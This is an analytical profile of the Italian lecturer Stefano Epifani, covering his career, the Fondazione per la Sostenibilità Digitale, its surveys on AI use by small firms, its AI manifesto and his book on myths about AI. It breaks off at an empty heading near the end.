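# Stefano Epifani: career, the Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale and public views on AI

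## Teaching, editing and present posts

Stefano Epifani is an Italian university teacher, editor and author. He is president of the Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale, a foundation in Rome that studies how digital technology and sustainable development affect each other. He taught for many years at Sapienza University of Rome, founded the online magazine Tech Economy, and published a book on digital sustainability in 2020. He uses the term to mean that digital technology should serve sustainable development and that the people who build it should also follow sustainability criteria.

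Journalists and members of parliament consult him as the foundation's president. The foundation surveys how Italians see and use technology, and he comments on the results. On 19 July 2026 the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, in *AI*, reported a foundation study in which 54% of owners of very small businesses did not use AI. The agency also quoted Epifani, who thought such owners needed to understand concretely what AI was for. In 2023 he submitted a paper to an inquiry into AI at the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian parliament.

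Most of the dates in Epifani's career come from a single biographical note in a press release of 22 April 2021 from the Digital Transformation Institute (2021), which was then becoming the foundation. According to the note, he had taught Internet Studies at Sapienza since 2003 and worked with United Nations agencies since 2010, and he founded Tech Economy in 2012 and the institute in 2015.

Outside documents confirm the Sapienza teaching and the presidency. The institute is the only source for the United Nations work and the founding years of the magazine and the institute. An organisation has good reason to get its own president's titles right, since colleagues would notice a mistake, but equally good reason to flatter him.

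### Sapienza and the word "docente"

*Internet Studies*, the syllabus for a course the Università di Urbino ran in 2019/20, describes the subject as an interdisciplinary field that covers the social, psychological, educational, political, technical, cultural and artistic aspects of the internet. A researcher in this field is more likely to study how people form opinions on a social network than how the network delivers their messages.

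Sapienza Università di Roma's online course catalogue, under *Stefano Epifani*, lists him as a lecturer in SPS/08, the Italian state's code for the sociology of cultural and communicative processes. *Avviso di vacanza insegnamenti A.A. 2026/2027* (2026), a notice from the Università per Stranieri di Perugia of courses that need teachers, gives the code's meaning. Sapienza therefore classifies him under sociology, not computer science or environmental science, which is relevant when he speaks about AI or the environment.

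Sapienza's catalogue entry is undated. It may be a few years old, because it uses the code SPS/08, which the Perugia notice lists as the former code for GSPS-06/A. This is weak evidence, since a university can leave an old code on a page for a long time.

The earliest outside evidence of Epifani's Sapienza post is a June 2011 invitation to *Costruire il consenso nell'era del Web2.0*, a conference of the Istituto di Studi Politici "S. Pio V" on how the internet changes the way politicians win support. The organisers introduced him as "Docente Università Sapienza". The conference launched a manual of online political communication that he had edited for the institute with Alessio Jacona, Roberto Lippi and Magda Paolillo.

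That afternoon, in a room of the Chamber of Deputies, a television journalist was to interview Antonio Palmieri, head of communication for the centre-right Popolo della Libertà, and Enrico Letta, then deputy secretary of the centre-left Partito Democratico. The programme also listed a second panel with the heads of Facebook and Google in Italy and Microsoft Italy's director of institutional relations. Epifani was therefore already doing work that brought technology companies and politicians together a year before he founded a magazine and long before he took up sustainability.

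The invitation is good evidence that Epifani held the teaching post, but it is not fully independent, since the organisers had commissioned his manual and may have printed the title he gave them. An error is unlikely, though, because Alberto Marinelli, also of Sapienza, was due to speak at the same event and would have known whether Epifani taught there. The two men stayed close professionally. By 2021 Marinelli directed Sapienza's Department of Communication and Social Research, had written the introduction to Epifani's book, and represented the foundation's scientific committee.

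The organisers called Marinelli "Docente Università Sapienza" too, which shows how little the word indicates about rank. "Docente" means someone who teaches a course. It can refer to a full professor with a permanent chair or to an outside professional whom a department hires for a single course in a single year. Epifani puts "Prof." before his name on his slides, but this doesn't establish his rank either, because Italians commonly use the title for anyone who teaches at a university, and for schoolteachers.

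Marinelli's department commonly hires teachers by the course. For 2025/26, Sapienza Università di Roma (2025) advertised 54 paid teaching assignments there under article 23 of Law 240 of 2010, which covers teaching contracts. The department reserved the right to withdraw or change the call if existing staff offered to take the courses, so the contracts cover teaching that permanent staff don't take on.

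In a call for 2023/24, Sapienza Università di Roma (2023) offered contract teachers €208.62 gross per credit, or about €1,880 for a nine-credit course. In return, the teacher gives lectures and seminars, meets students and sits on examination boards until the last session of the year. The department also stated that the contract gives no claim to a permanent university post.

Neither call names Epifani, and his arrangement may have been different. But they explain why his eighteen years of teaching at Sapienza, from 2003 to 2021, don't imply that he held a professorial chair. The last firm date for that teaching is April 2021, when the institute described it in the present tense.

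### Work for United Nations agencies

The Digital Transformation Institute described Epifani as an international adviser who since 2010 had collaborated with "various" United Nations agencies and other institutions on digital transformation in sustainable urban development. This roughly means using digital technology to improve how cities grow and run their services.

The institute named no agency, city or project, and "collaborates" could mean anything from a long consultancy to a few conference talks.

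The interest in cities is credible given some of the people on the foundation's committees in 2021. They included Maurizio Carta, a professor of urban planning at Palermo, Raffaele Gareri, the chief digital officer of the city of Rome, and Natalia Garcia of the Siemens foundation in Colombia, who had spent twelve years at the United Nations in Latin America. Their membership is not evidence of a commission, which remains the least supported item in his biography.

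### Tech Economy and Tech Economy 2030

Epifani founded Tech Economy in 2012. By 2018 it was a business technology magazine that covered a wide range of topics, judging by eighteen articles it posted on Telegram between 20 and 29 June that year (Tech Economy, 2018). Their subjects included cloud software for large companies, electronic invoicing, millennial doctors, the changing job of the finance director, and a lawyers' conference on humans and machines. The magazine also posted a notice of Carlo Piana's new book on open-source software, an opinion piece on whether to side with the government, and a column on a social media blunder by the US State Department.

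Much of the magazine's material came from companies and research firms. The security company Kaspersky supplied figures on malware that mines cryptocurrency on victims' computers. The marketing director of Aruba, which sells certified email, wrote an article on why nothing could replace it. Certified email is an Italian system that gives a message the legal force of a registered letter. Such contributions are normal in the trade press, but they make the magazine closer to an industry forum than to investigative journalism.

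It already covered AI. One article reported that only 20% of Italian companies said they had adopted AI, and that 5% of those considered their use mature. Another 36% had recently begun experimenting with it or were planning to.

Only two of the eighteen articles dealt with sustainability, one on start-ups in farming and food and the other on Italian companies that had become greener without announcing it.

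Epifani's own talks from that year had a similar emphasis. In *La Trasformazione Digitale?*, given at the 2018 conference of GARR, the network that connects Italian universities and research centres, he argued that digital transformation is "a revolution of meaning". He distinguished automating a process, redesigning a process, and digital transformation proper, which people tend to confuse. He also separated the process dimension, which lies inside an organisation and concerns how it does its work, from the dimension of meaning, which lies outside and concerns what is worth doing at all.

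His example was the difference between sales, which looks for buyers for an existing product, and marketing, which studies the market first and then looks for a product. He suggested that a company that only digitises what it already does may similarly perfect something nobody will want, because some industries grow while others change or die. He warned that ignoring these changes does not work.

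He also joked about statistics. Shortly after showing European data on digital progress, he put up a quotation he attributed to Lewis Carroll, to the effect that plenty of figures will inspire trust whether or not they are accurate. The joke is worth remembering when reading his foundation's survey figures, which newspapers now report.

The text of the 2018 slides does not mention sustainability. Less than three years later, on 25 March 2021, Epifani gave a presentation about how sustainability mobilises crowds, changes what people buy and attracts investment. He signed it as president of the institute, author of *Sostenibilità Digitale* and director of Tech Economy 2030. The environmental association Kyoto Club put the presentation online.

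The magazine therefore changed its name between the summer of 2018 and March 2021. Two of the June 2018 posts show the new name, but their links lead to the old web address like the rest, and Telegram probably refreshed those previews later. The added number points to Agenda 2030, the programme of 17 sustainable development goals that the United Nations adopted in 2015. The institute presented a manifesto for digital sustainability in December 2019, and Epifani's book followed in 2020. The founder most likely renamed the magazine because he had taken up digital sustainability and was moving the magazine in the same direction.

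In its press release of April 2021, the Digital Transformation Institute called Tech Economy 2030 the first Italian digital magazine devoted to digital sustainability. It also used "first" for the foundation and the book. The claim about the magazine cannot apply from its launch in 2012, because six years later it still covered technology in general. It may well be true of the later years, but Epifani himself has done much to promote the phrase "digital sustainability", and it is fairly easy to be first in a field one has defined. The institute did not compare the magazine with any other publication.

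No document shows Epifani as the magazine's director after March 2021. A month later, the institute described him as its founder and did not mention a directorship. The omission proves little, since short biographies leave things out, but slides from 2021 don't justify calling him the director today.

### Pavia and the presidency

By September 2023 Epifani was using a different academic title. He signed *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale*, a paper he submitted to the Chamber's committee on industry, commerce and tourism, as president of the foundation and "Docente di Sostenibilità Digitale" at the University of Pavia. For the first time, his teaching title matched the names of his foundation and book.

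The Chamber published the paper, but the words on the cover are Epifani's own description of himself in an official setting. The description is believable. Pavia's Digital4Good Lab was among the foundation's members and partners as early as 2021, and the lab's coordinator, Stefano Denicolai, sat on the foundation's committees. Denicolai also directed a master's degree and the executive MBA at Pavia, and a course on digital sustainability would fit well in such programmes. As in Rome, "docente" does not specify Epifani's rank.

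Epifani may still have been teaching at Sapienza when he used the new title. People with two teaching posts often sign with whichever title suits the occasion, and the Pavia title was the obvious choice for a paper from a foundation for digital sustainability. The latest source for his Pavia teaching dates from September 2023, so describing either university post in the present tense would require a newer source.

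The evidence for his presidency is much stronger. He signed as president of the institute in 2018 and March 2021, then as president of the foundation in 2023, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor gave him the same title in July 2026. The agency was reporting on the foundation's own study and very likely took the title from the foundation, but the foundation is about as good a source as there is on who its president is.

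## The foundation, its documents and its surveys

### From institute to foundation

On 22 April 2021, Earth Day, Epifani's institute announced that it had become a recognised foundation. This means the Italian state has granted it legal personality, so it can own property and is liable for its debts separately from the people who run it. Recognition implies no judgement about the quality of a foundation's research.

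The new body extended its old name to Digital Transformation Institute – Fondazione di Ricerca per la Sostenibilità Digitale, though in public it now mostly uses Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale. It later signed a memorandum with AgID, the Italian state's digital agency. The *Protocollo d'intesa tra l'Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale e la Digital Transformation Institute* lists the long name, the same tax code as the 2021 announcement, and Epifani as president and legal representative, so this is still the same organisation. The suffix after its name changed from ONLUS, an old tax status for non-profit organisations, to ETS, the category that replaced it under a 2017 reform.

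In 2021 the Digital Transformation Institute listed thirteen companies and associations as "members and partners". They included the energy companies Enel and Eni, the network equipment maker Cisco Italia, the polling company Ipsos, the shopkeepers' association Confcommercio, and the software companies Fincons and EHT. It also listed six university departments and schools, two at Sapienza and one each at Pavia, Cagliari, Palermo and Ca' Foscari in Venice. The only founding member it named was Emanuele Spampinato, the head of EHT.

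The foundation has a steering committee and a scientific committee. Supporting members, including companies, appoint delegates to them, and partner universities and institutions add their own representatives. Enel's delegate ran its digital division, and Eni's was its head of digital communication strategy. The 2021 announcement listed the members of both committees together, so it is hard to tell which of them had a say in research.

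The academic side has grown since then. *Assegnati i premi "Digital Sustainability Award" alle migliori tesi sulla sostenibilità digitale* (2024), which the Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale published in April 2024, lists fourteen universities in the foundation's network, along with the political studies institute that had commissioned Epifani's 2011 manual. It also names four members of the scientific committee, all academics, who were the jury for a thesis prize that the foundation ran with EHT.

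### Digital sustainability in two directions

The first direction of digital sustainability is using technology to reach environmental, economic and social goals, and the second is applying those goals to the technology itself. An example of the first is software that reads sensors in a building and turns down the heating in empty rooms. In one of the theses that won a prize in 2024, Francesca Marcello at Cagliari used data from wearable devices to recognise what people were doing at home and run their appliances to balance energy savings against comfort.

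The second direction concerns the software's own drawbacks. If the system saves an office 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year while its sensors and servers use 1,500, it achieves its purpose, with a net saving of 8,500. Someone following the second direction would still ask whether the servers could run on 500, and might set a limit. They would also ask how long the sensors last and who sees the data about when people are at home.

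The second question makes the idea more than an argument for buying technology. It is also the question on which the foundation's documents differ most in how much they require.

### The manifesto and the book

The institute presented its *Manifesto per la Sostenibilità Digitale* at the Chamber of Deputies in December 2019. It has ten short points. The first repeats Epifani's theme that digital transformation changes the meaning of what people do as well as how they do it. The next three are that everyone shares responsibility for where technology goes, that people can steer it only in part, and that it changes society in return. The institute then dismisses the question of whether technology is good or bad, and proposes to minimise its harmful effects and make the most of its good ones. Points six to eight are that technology should serve people, that a positive effect means a contribution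 to a sustainable society, and that the criteria in Agenda 2030 should guide the choices.

Only the last two points of the manifesto assign tasks to particular groups. Academics, researchers, journalists and other intellectuals should spread knowledge of technology. Decision makers should favour "maximum technological development" and steer it towards a sustainable world "without slowing progress". This condition fits badly with the second direction, because a strict limit on data centres' energy use might well slow progress, at least for a while. The manifesto contains no rule for such a case.

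The foundation attached a later version to its Digital Sustainability Paper, with two of the points merged to leave nine. It also added that people should weigh good and bad effects with a view to a "positive balance", and it added "IT actors" to the academics and journalists who should spread knowledge of technology. The first addition weakens the second direction further, since the office software above already has a positive balance. The second addition gives people in the technology industry a part in educating the public about technology.

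The institute said that "numerous ministers" had signed the manifesto, but it did not name them. The manifesto's ten points are so general that signing it commits a minister to very little. The institute began presenting the manifesto in schools in 2020.

Epifani's book *Sostenibilità digitale* came out the same year. Its subtitle says that sustainability cannot do without digital transformation, which covers only the first direction. He examines the effects of technology on the goals of Agenda 2030 and the public policies he thinks they require. He wrote the book for digital specialists and for people who work on sustainability without a technical background. The preface is by Enrico Giovannini, a former spokesman of the Italian alliance for sustainable development, who was minister of infrastructure by April 2021. The institute reported sales of more than 4,000 copies within a few months.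 That would be respectable for an Italian essay on policy, but the figure comes from the author's own organisation.

### What the foundation asked of the state

The Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale makes its most concrete requests in its *Digital Sustainability Paper*, which followed a conference it held in November 2022. The paper credits more than seventy contributors and lists their employers, which include the Senate, the revenue agency, the national statistics institute, Enel, Cisco, Intesa Sanpaolo and PwC. Only five contributors are listed under a university. The listing of an employer does not mean that it approved the text.

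The foundation addressed the paper to public institutions and linked most of its six chapters to money in Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan, such as €556 million for a platform on which public offices exchange data. It asked parliament and government for a single legal code on digital sustainability, covering topics such as the carbon footprint of digital technology, accessibility and open data. It also asked for schools at every level to teach the good and bad effects of digital technology, and for research funding specifically for "digital sustainability".

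The second direction has some force here. The foundation wanted zero-carbon policies and renewable energy to be binding conditions for public data centres. It asked for tax and other incentives to make hardware and software last longer. It also warned public offices against relying on a single supplier, which is not an obvious position for a body whose members include large technology suppliers.

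Other requests would help the foundation itself. It proposed requiring suppliers to meet digital sustainability measures to qualify for public money, and in the same chapter it described a set of measures it had just helped to write. There is no sign that parliament has passed the single code.

### The reference practice UNI 147:2023

*Sostenibilità digitale* (UNI/PdR 147:2023), which the Italian standards body UNI published on 6 July 2023, contains the requirements and indicators that a digital project must meet to count as consistent with the United Nations goals. Its 58 indicators cover environmental, economic and social effects. The foundation calls the procedure a self-assessment, so an organisation can score its own project without an outside inspector. This keeps the cost down, but the reliability of a good score depends on the people who gave it.

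The document is also only a "reference practice", and UNI, the standards body, explained in the preface to the draft, *Sostenibilità dei progetti di trasformazione digitale* (2023), that it was not a national standard. It collects practices shared within the organisation that signed an agreement with UNI, in this case Epifani's foundation. His staff also did much of the work. Marras, the foundation's director for the public sector, wrote in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) that he had coordinated the working groups. UNI's involvement still has some value, because it put the draft out for public comment and put its name on the result.

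The trade publication LineaEDP quoted Epifani as calling the practice the first document developed at European level for assessing the digital sustainability of digital transformation projects. As with the claim about the magazine, there is reason to be cautious about this one.

The best evidence that the practice is still active comes from UNI, which held a free webinar on it in September 2023 and opened a consultation on a revised version, *Sostenibilità digitale* (2025), in April 2025. In the same year UNI (2025) consulted on a second practice, about digital sustainability in communication and advertising. UNI therefore now uses the term beyond the original practice, though the foundation may have proposed the second one as well. Use by others is harder to find, and searches found no company or ministry that had scored a project with the 58 indicators and published the result.

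### The surveys of 2021 and 2023

The foundation runs a survey programme called the Observatory. The first results appeared in the announcement of April 2021. In that survey, 74% of Italians believed that climate change and pollution were immediate priorities, and 40% thought that respect for nature should come before even collective interests. But the institute wrote that only 12% realised what putting the environment first would mean for public decisions and personal behaviour.

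The institute gave no sample size, method or question wording with these figures. This omission matters most for the 12% figure. People can report that they think climate change is urgent, but not that they fail to realise something, so the researchers must have decided which answers counted as realising it. Someone who expected green policies to be cheap might have been ignorant, or might have disagreed with the researchers.

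The same problem came up in 2024, when the foundation introduced its thesis prize with the finding that three in ten young people did not consider technology crucial to fighting climate change. The foundation treated this as a gap in their education, but it is also a defensible opinion. Someone might hold it, for example, because they think carbon taxes matter more.

The wording is available for 2023. Epifani reported in his slides for the Chamber of Deputies that 71% of entrepreneurs agreed that AI would have a strong impact on Italian small and medium-sized firms, while 38% agreed that it would have a strong impact on their own firm. The slides give no sample or method.

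The two answers are compatible. If AI strongly affected 38% of small firms, most people would call that a strong impact on small firms in general, and the other 62% would still have been right about their own firms. Some respondents may well have been in denial, though, and believed that AI would change every business except theirs.

### The 2026 survey of very small firms

The July 2026 survey covered micro-businesses, which have fewer than ten workers and include self-employed professionals. Of the owners surveyed, 54% did not use AI. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that 47% of these non-users did not know what AI could be used for. Although 92% of owners saw technology in general as an opportunity, only 1% considered it a source of competitive advantage, and 31% still worked almost entirely without digital tools. The agency did not give the sample size or the method.

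The 47% is a share of the non-users, or about a quarter of all the owners. La Repubblica's *Microimprese, il 47% non usa l'Intelligenza artificiale* reported in its headline that 47% of all micro-businesses don't use AI because they don't know what it is for, which is nearly twice the real share.

If 54% did not use AI, then 46% did, which is surprisingly high compared with other surveys. *Imprese e ICT* (2025), from the national statistics institute Istat, reported that 16.4% of firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2025, up from 8.2% a year earlier. Larger firms generally adopt such technology sooner. Huffington Post's *Microimprese, cresce (poco) la cultura finanziaria. Ma l'AI resta un vero mistero* reported that the Bank of Italy found only 5% of small firms using AI. Banca d'Italia's *Seconda indagine sull'alfabetizzazione finanziaria e le competenze di finanza digitale* (2026)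 states that the bank surveyed 5,000 small firms in the first half of 2025.

Growth in AI use over a year explains part of the difference, and differing definitions of AI use probably explain more. An owner who asks a chatbot to polish an email may tell one interviewer that the business uses AI and another that it doesn't. The foundation may also have reached unusually digital owners, since 56% of them spent at least four hours a day working at a computer. If so, its survey overstates AI use among micro-businesses as a whole.

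### Lack of awareness or sound judgement

Epifani's explanation, quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, is a gap between the skills owners claim and what they do with technology. He says the one or few people who run the business focus on the present and never develop a real awareness of what technology could offer. He wants incentives that are simple, widely available and based on concrete cases.

The 47% supports him, because owners who don't know what AI could be for haven't considered and rejected it. Istat's figures are roughly consistent with this. Lack of skills held back almost 60% of the firms that considered investing in AI and then didn't, though that group excludes firms that saw no use for AI from the start.

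Many owners may instead be right that AI isn't worth the trouble. A plumber or a hairdresser might save an hour a week on quotes and messages. The owners don't seem afraid of technology. In the survey, 72% considered themselves at least fairly competent with it, and according to L'Indipendente's *In Italia i media elogiano l'IA* (2026), only 2% saw AI as a risk to their business. L'Indipendente also reported that more than half either did not know how to use AI effectively or saw no economic advantage in it. The first answer fits Epifani's explanation and the second fits the alternative, so the combined figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

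The owners' forecasts are more informative, with 63.5% expecting AI to have no significant effect on their business within three to five years, compared with the 54% who did not use it. If both percentages refer to all the owners, then at least 9.5% of owners, or about a fifth of those who used AI, expected little from it. Lack of awareness is a poor explanation for their low expectations.

Owners could still be wrong about the future. They are good judges of whether a tool helps today, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will do in five years, and the technology is changing quickly. The most plausible reading is that about a quarter of owners lack the awareness Epifani describes, a good number have judged the present reasonably, and many in both groups may be underestimating what is coming.

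Owners' self-reported answers are good evidence of what they believe and expect, and weaker evidence of how skilled they are. They can't show whether a particular business would gain from AI. Testing that would require helping a random selection of owners try AI on their own work, then checking a year later whether they still used it and whether it had benefited their business.

Walter Ferri, who wrote the article in L'Indipendente, blamed the suppliers instead. He argued that AI companies still hadn't given concrete examples of how to use their products after years on the market. Epifani made a similar request for concrete cases.

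### Members' interests

Cisco, Fincons and EHT, all members of the foundation, earn money when Italian organisations buy more digital technology. They therefore have a stake in how people explain small firms' reluctance to buy it. If the firms don't know what the technology can do for them, the remedy is training, publicity and public incentives, all of which bring in customers, whereas if it offers them little, these members have much less to sell. Membership also gives them some reputation. On its web page *Digital Transformation Institute*, Fincons Group presents the foundation as the first recognised Italian research foundation in its field.

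None of this shows that a member influenced a survey. The academics on the scientific committee have reputations to protect, and Ipsos, a member in 2021, knows how to run a poll. But neither the 2021 announcement nor the 2024 one says who writes the questionnaires or what members pay. Universities also have an interest, since the foundation has asked the state to fund research in its field.

Other organisations that surveyed small firms in 2026 had interests of their own. *L'Italia crede nell'intelligenza artificiale, ma non la usa* (Magistroni, 2026) reported an Ipsos survey for Meta, which develops AI. In that survey, 68% of small and medium-sized firms recognised the benefits of AI but only 25% used it daily, and 45% thought that sector-specific training could increase their use (Engage, *PMI italiane, il 68% riconosce i benefici dell'IA*, 2026). A group of associations that included software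 producers and Confcommercio was asking the government for a digital investment incentive, and cited a survey of 1,232 firms in which cost was the main obstacle for 56% (Ophelia, *Digitale, il costo frena una PMI su due*, 2026).

The technology company identified training as an obstacle in its survey, the associations that wanted a subsidy identified cost, and a foundation that exists to spread awareness identified a lack of awareness. All three obstacles are probably real, but respondents usually report the obstacles they are asked about, and none of these organisations had much reason to ask owners whether they were better off without the product.

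## What he says about artificial intelligence

### The hearing of September 2023

In August 2023 the industry committee of the Chamber of Deputies voted unanimously to open an inquiry into AI and Italian industry. It heard 82 organisations and experts over 17 sittings, according to its final document, approved in April 2024. The foundation appeared on 27 September 2023, the same day as Meta and Microsoft.

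Epifani started from three premises: Europe takes a conservative approach to AI, Italy has no digital sovereignty over it (the ability to control the digital technology a country depends on), and small and medium-sized Italian firms will mostly be users of AI services. He then asked what criteria would let a market in AI services develop sustainably and in a way that suits such firms. He didn't ask the committee how Italy might build large AI models of its own.

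The committee's evidence mostly supports the second and third premises. The committee described the dominance of the United States and China in generative AI as absolute, and found that private American companies held almost all of the market for mass data storage. It ranked Italy fifth in the world for computing power, partly because of the upgraded supercomputer at Cineca, a consortium of universities, but a research machine doesn't give a furniture maker control over the chatbot it uses.

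The third premise may have been optimistic in 2023. Large companies accounted for 90% of Italy's €760 million AI market that year, and small and medium-sized firms split the rest about equally with public offices. Their combined share was roughly €38 million, so most of these firms were barely using AI yet.

### Twelve criteria for sustainable AI

Epifani's slides list twelve characteristics of sustainable AI. The Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale's *Manifesto per la Sostenibilità Digitale dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), which he submitted to the same hearing, defines each of them.

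Four concern the people a system affects. Developers should build in respect for human dignity and fundamental rights from the start, and users should fully control their data. Systems should not treat groups unequally, whether the bias comes from the training data or from the designers' choices. People with disabilities should be able to use the systems on equal terms.

Transparency means that suppliers should be open about training data, sources, logic and algorithms. Recognisability means that users should easily be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and that anything it produces should carry a standard mark, such as a watermark or a digital certificate. Transparency is much harder to achieve. Few of the commercial chatbots that Italian firms use would meet the foundation's definition, because their makers treat training data and methods as trade secrets.

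Three more criteria deal with danger. Security covers protecting information, but the foundation also wants systems to be verifiably safe at every stage. Nobody yet knows how to verify that for a large language model, so a strict reading would exclude most of the products that small firms might want. "Revoca" (revocation) means that a person can supervise a system effectively and step in where necessary. Proportionality means that safeguards and rules should be stricter when the possible harm is greater. The foundation compares a picture in the style of Rembrandt, a system that screens moles for cancer, and a fake video of an attack on the Pentagon. All three could come from similar technology, but it would make little sense to regulate them alike.

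Interoperability and portability are the criteria that follow most directly from Epifani's premises. Under these criteria, a shop that had kept its stock records and customers' questions in one company's AI assistant for three years could export them in a structured format and move to a competitor whose product used the same open standards. The foundation wrote that AI must not create new "walled gardens". These criteria would also suit the large customers who helped Epifani prepare the presentation, including managers from Enel and the gas distributor Italgas.

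The last criterion is energy efficiency, in both training and daily use. It applies the second direction of digital sustainability, that technology should itself meet sustainability criteria. The foundation set no limit on consumption, so it is hard to say which systems would fail this criterion.

A small firm could check very few of the twelve itself. A bakery, for example, can test whether its data will export, but it can't audit a model's training data for bias. Someone else would have to check the rest, probably under a legal duty, which is relevant to Epifani's later complaint about European rules.

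### The manifesto's requests to institutions

Most of the rest of the AI manifesto consists of requests to public institutions. The Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale wanted them to inform and train citizens, build skills in firms and public offices, and support research. It advised researchers to look for approaches that suit Italy rather than chase foreign ones that would be hard to copy. It also wrote that AI would inevitably harm some organisations, professionals and workers, and asked for help for them, but named no measure or budget for this.

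A longer position paper accompanies the manifesto. An interdisciplinary working group coordinated by Marzio Bonelli of the company MM wrote it, so its statements are not necessarily Epifani's. The group tried to connect the characteristics of an AI system to the 17 goals of Agenda 2030. Some of the connections are thin. For example, the group tied energy efficiency mainly to the health goal, arguing that less computing helps the environment and a better environment helps health, but that reasoning could connect almost any good quality in a system to almost any goal.

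The group also insisted that its principles should not work as prohibitions that weaken the technology. The foundation's general manifesto likewise includes a condition about not slowing progress. But a principle that never prohibits anything is only advice, and at least some of the twelve, such as non-discrimination, can't work without prohibiting something.

### "The theatre of thinking machines"

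Epifani's 2025 book, *Il teatro delle macchine pensanti*, is about how people imagine AI. The title means "the theatre of thinking machines", and the subtitle promises ten false myths and ways to overcome them. On 30 October 2025 the Fondazione Bassetti, which works on responsibility in innovation, hosted a discussion of the book. By its account, Epifani divides the myths into five types:

- AI is intelligent.
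- Artificial neural networks are like biological ones.
- Machines can become all-knowing.
- Machines are like people, which encourages users to hand their thinking over to them.
- AI can have an ethics of its own.

The reception was friendly. In *The theatre of thinking machines*, a review for the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, De Laurentiis called the book tidy and pragmatic and raised no objection to its argument. The speakers at the Fondazione Bassetti also largely agreed with Epifani.

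The comparison with the brain is the easiest myth to check. An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights. A living neuron is a cell with its own chemistry, and it keeps changing throughout life. Epifani is right that the likeness is loose, though his foundation's 2023 position paper had described artificial neurons that "communicate" by signals. But this difference doesn't establish what a machine can do, since a pocket calculator does sums correctly without anything like a brain.

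The myth of infallibility probably does the most practical harm. De Laurentiis explains that AI systems make mistakes and "do not know they are wrong". An accountant who asks a chatbot for a filing deadline may get a false date, stated as confidently as a true one. De Laurentiis also reports that AI does not "hallucinate", the usual word for such errors. The objection makes sense because the word suggests a mind that normally perceives the world and has briefly stopped doing so, whereas a chatbot produces false sentences by the same process as true ones.

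On neutrality, De Laurentiis quotes Epifani's description of AI as "nothing more than a sophisticated amplifier", which returns the data it receives in a stronger form. If a bank trained a system on decades of loan decisions that disfavoured women, the system could well go on disfavouring them, and the bank might think the result objective because a computer had produced it. This danger is real, but the amplifier image leaves out the bias that developers can introduce when they choose which answers to reward during training. The foundation's own criterion on discrimination covers design choices as well as data.

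### Is AI "not intelligent"?

At the Fondazione Bassetti, Epifani defined intelligence as the ability to understand, reason and solve problems, but above all to give meaning to experience. He described it as the process by which "the human being" recognises connections, interprets contexts and produces knowledge. He said AI is not intelligent by this definition, but appears so because its makers designed it to hold conversations.

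Performance alone can't refute Epifani, because however many problems a system solves, he can answer that it has no experience and so nothing to give meaning to. Whether it has any is a hard philosophical question that good exam results don't settle. But the definition also mentions the human being, which comes close to excluding machines before anyone has examined one. Epifani acknowledged that some people criticise such definitions as centred on humans, but then used one.

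The definition has another drawback. It includes solving problems, which AI systems do, so the verdict that AI is "not intelligent" depends entirely on the part about meaning. A business owner who hears that verdict will probably mistake it for information about what AI can do. The foundation's 2023 manifesto defined AI by its display of typically human abilities, including reasoning and creativity. That definition is compatible with his later view, since displaying an ability may differ from having it, but it gives a much better idea of what the technology is for.

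People often go from saying that AI is not intelligent to the stronger claim that it only recombines probable text and can't produce anything new. De Laurentiis, speaking for himself, comes close to this when he describes the models as purely statistical predictive systems that piece together probable sequences. The Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale stated it outright in the 2023 position paper, saying that AI, including generative AI, could not invent anything new and was a powerful "statistical correlator" of existing knowledge. Unlike Epifani's definition, this claim can be tested against evidence.

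The results of 2026 are strong evidence against it. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The model can't have copied the disproof from its training data, because nobody had found one, and repeating what Erdős believed would have given the wrong answer.

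In another case, by July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was very quick to check and very unlikely to be found by brute force.

Mathematicians work largely by combining known techniques, and nobody concludes that they invent nothing. The same applies to the models, even if they only combined techniques that mathematicians already knew, as a defender of the foundation's claim could argue. If recombination can settle a question that had been open for eighty years, we shouldn't expect little from a system just because it recombines. The foundation was writing in 2023 about much weaker systems, and it specified "current" AI, so its claim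 may have been closer to the truth for the chatbots it had in mind.

In October 2025, Matteo Mille, a sales and operations executive at Microsoft Italia, made a related claim at the Fondazione Bassetti. He said it was wrong to associate a machine's ability to generate content with an ability to intuit a solution, which he called impossible. Seven months later, a machine arrived at a mathematical solution that nobody had found before, which contradicts Mille's claim if that is what intuiting means. If it means having a certain inner experience, the mathematical results don't contradict his claim, just as they don't contradict Epifani's.

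This does not weaken Epifani's warnings about error and bias. They may matter more now, because someone who reads that AI has overturned a famous conjecture is more likely to trust it with other tasks, such as a tax return.

### Catastrophic risk

Searches found no statement by Epifani himself on loss of control, AI much more capable than today's, or the risk of a catastrophe. The closest is the 2023 position paper, in which the Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale wrote that apocalyptic futures had no scientific basis. The working group thought public debate should turn to real problems, such as whether a result is reliable, whether it violates privacy or dignity, and how the platforms might use it. It also denied that AI's risks resembled those that followed the discovery of nuclear fission.

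"No scientific basis" was too strong even then. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to develop modern neural networks, signed it. They may be wrong, but the group didn't mention their view or explain why it thought they were mistaken.

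Epifani filed the paper with parliament as the foundation's president, so he presumably found it acceptable, but filing it falls short of stating a considered view of his own. Judging by De Laurentiis's account, the book doesn't state one either. De Laurentiis calls it a counter to "utopian or catastrophist narratives", but that is a reviewer's comment on its tone. The claim that AI isn't intelligent doesn't imply a view either, because a system could do great damage whether or not it gives meaning to anything.

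### Ethics and transparency

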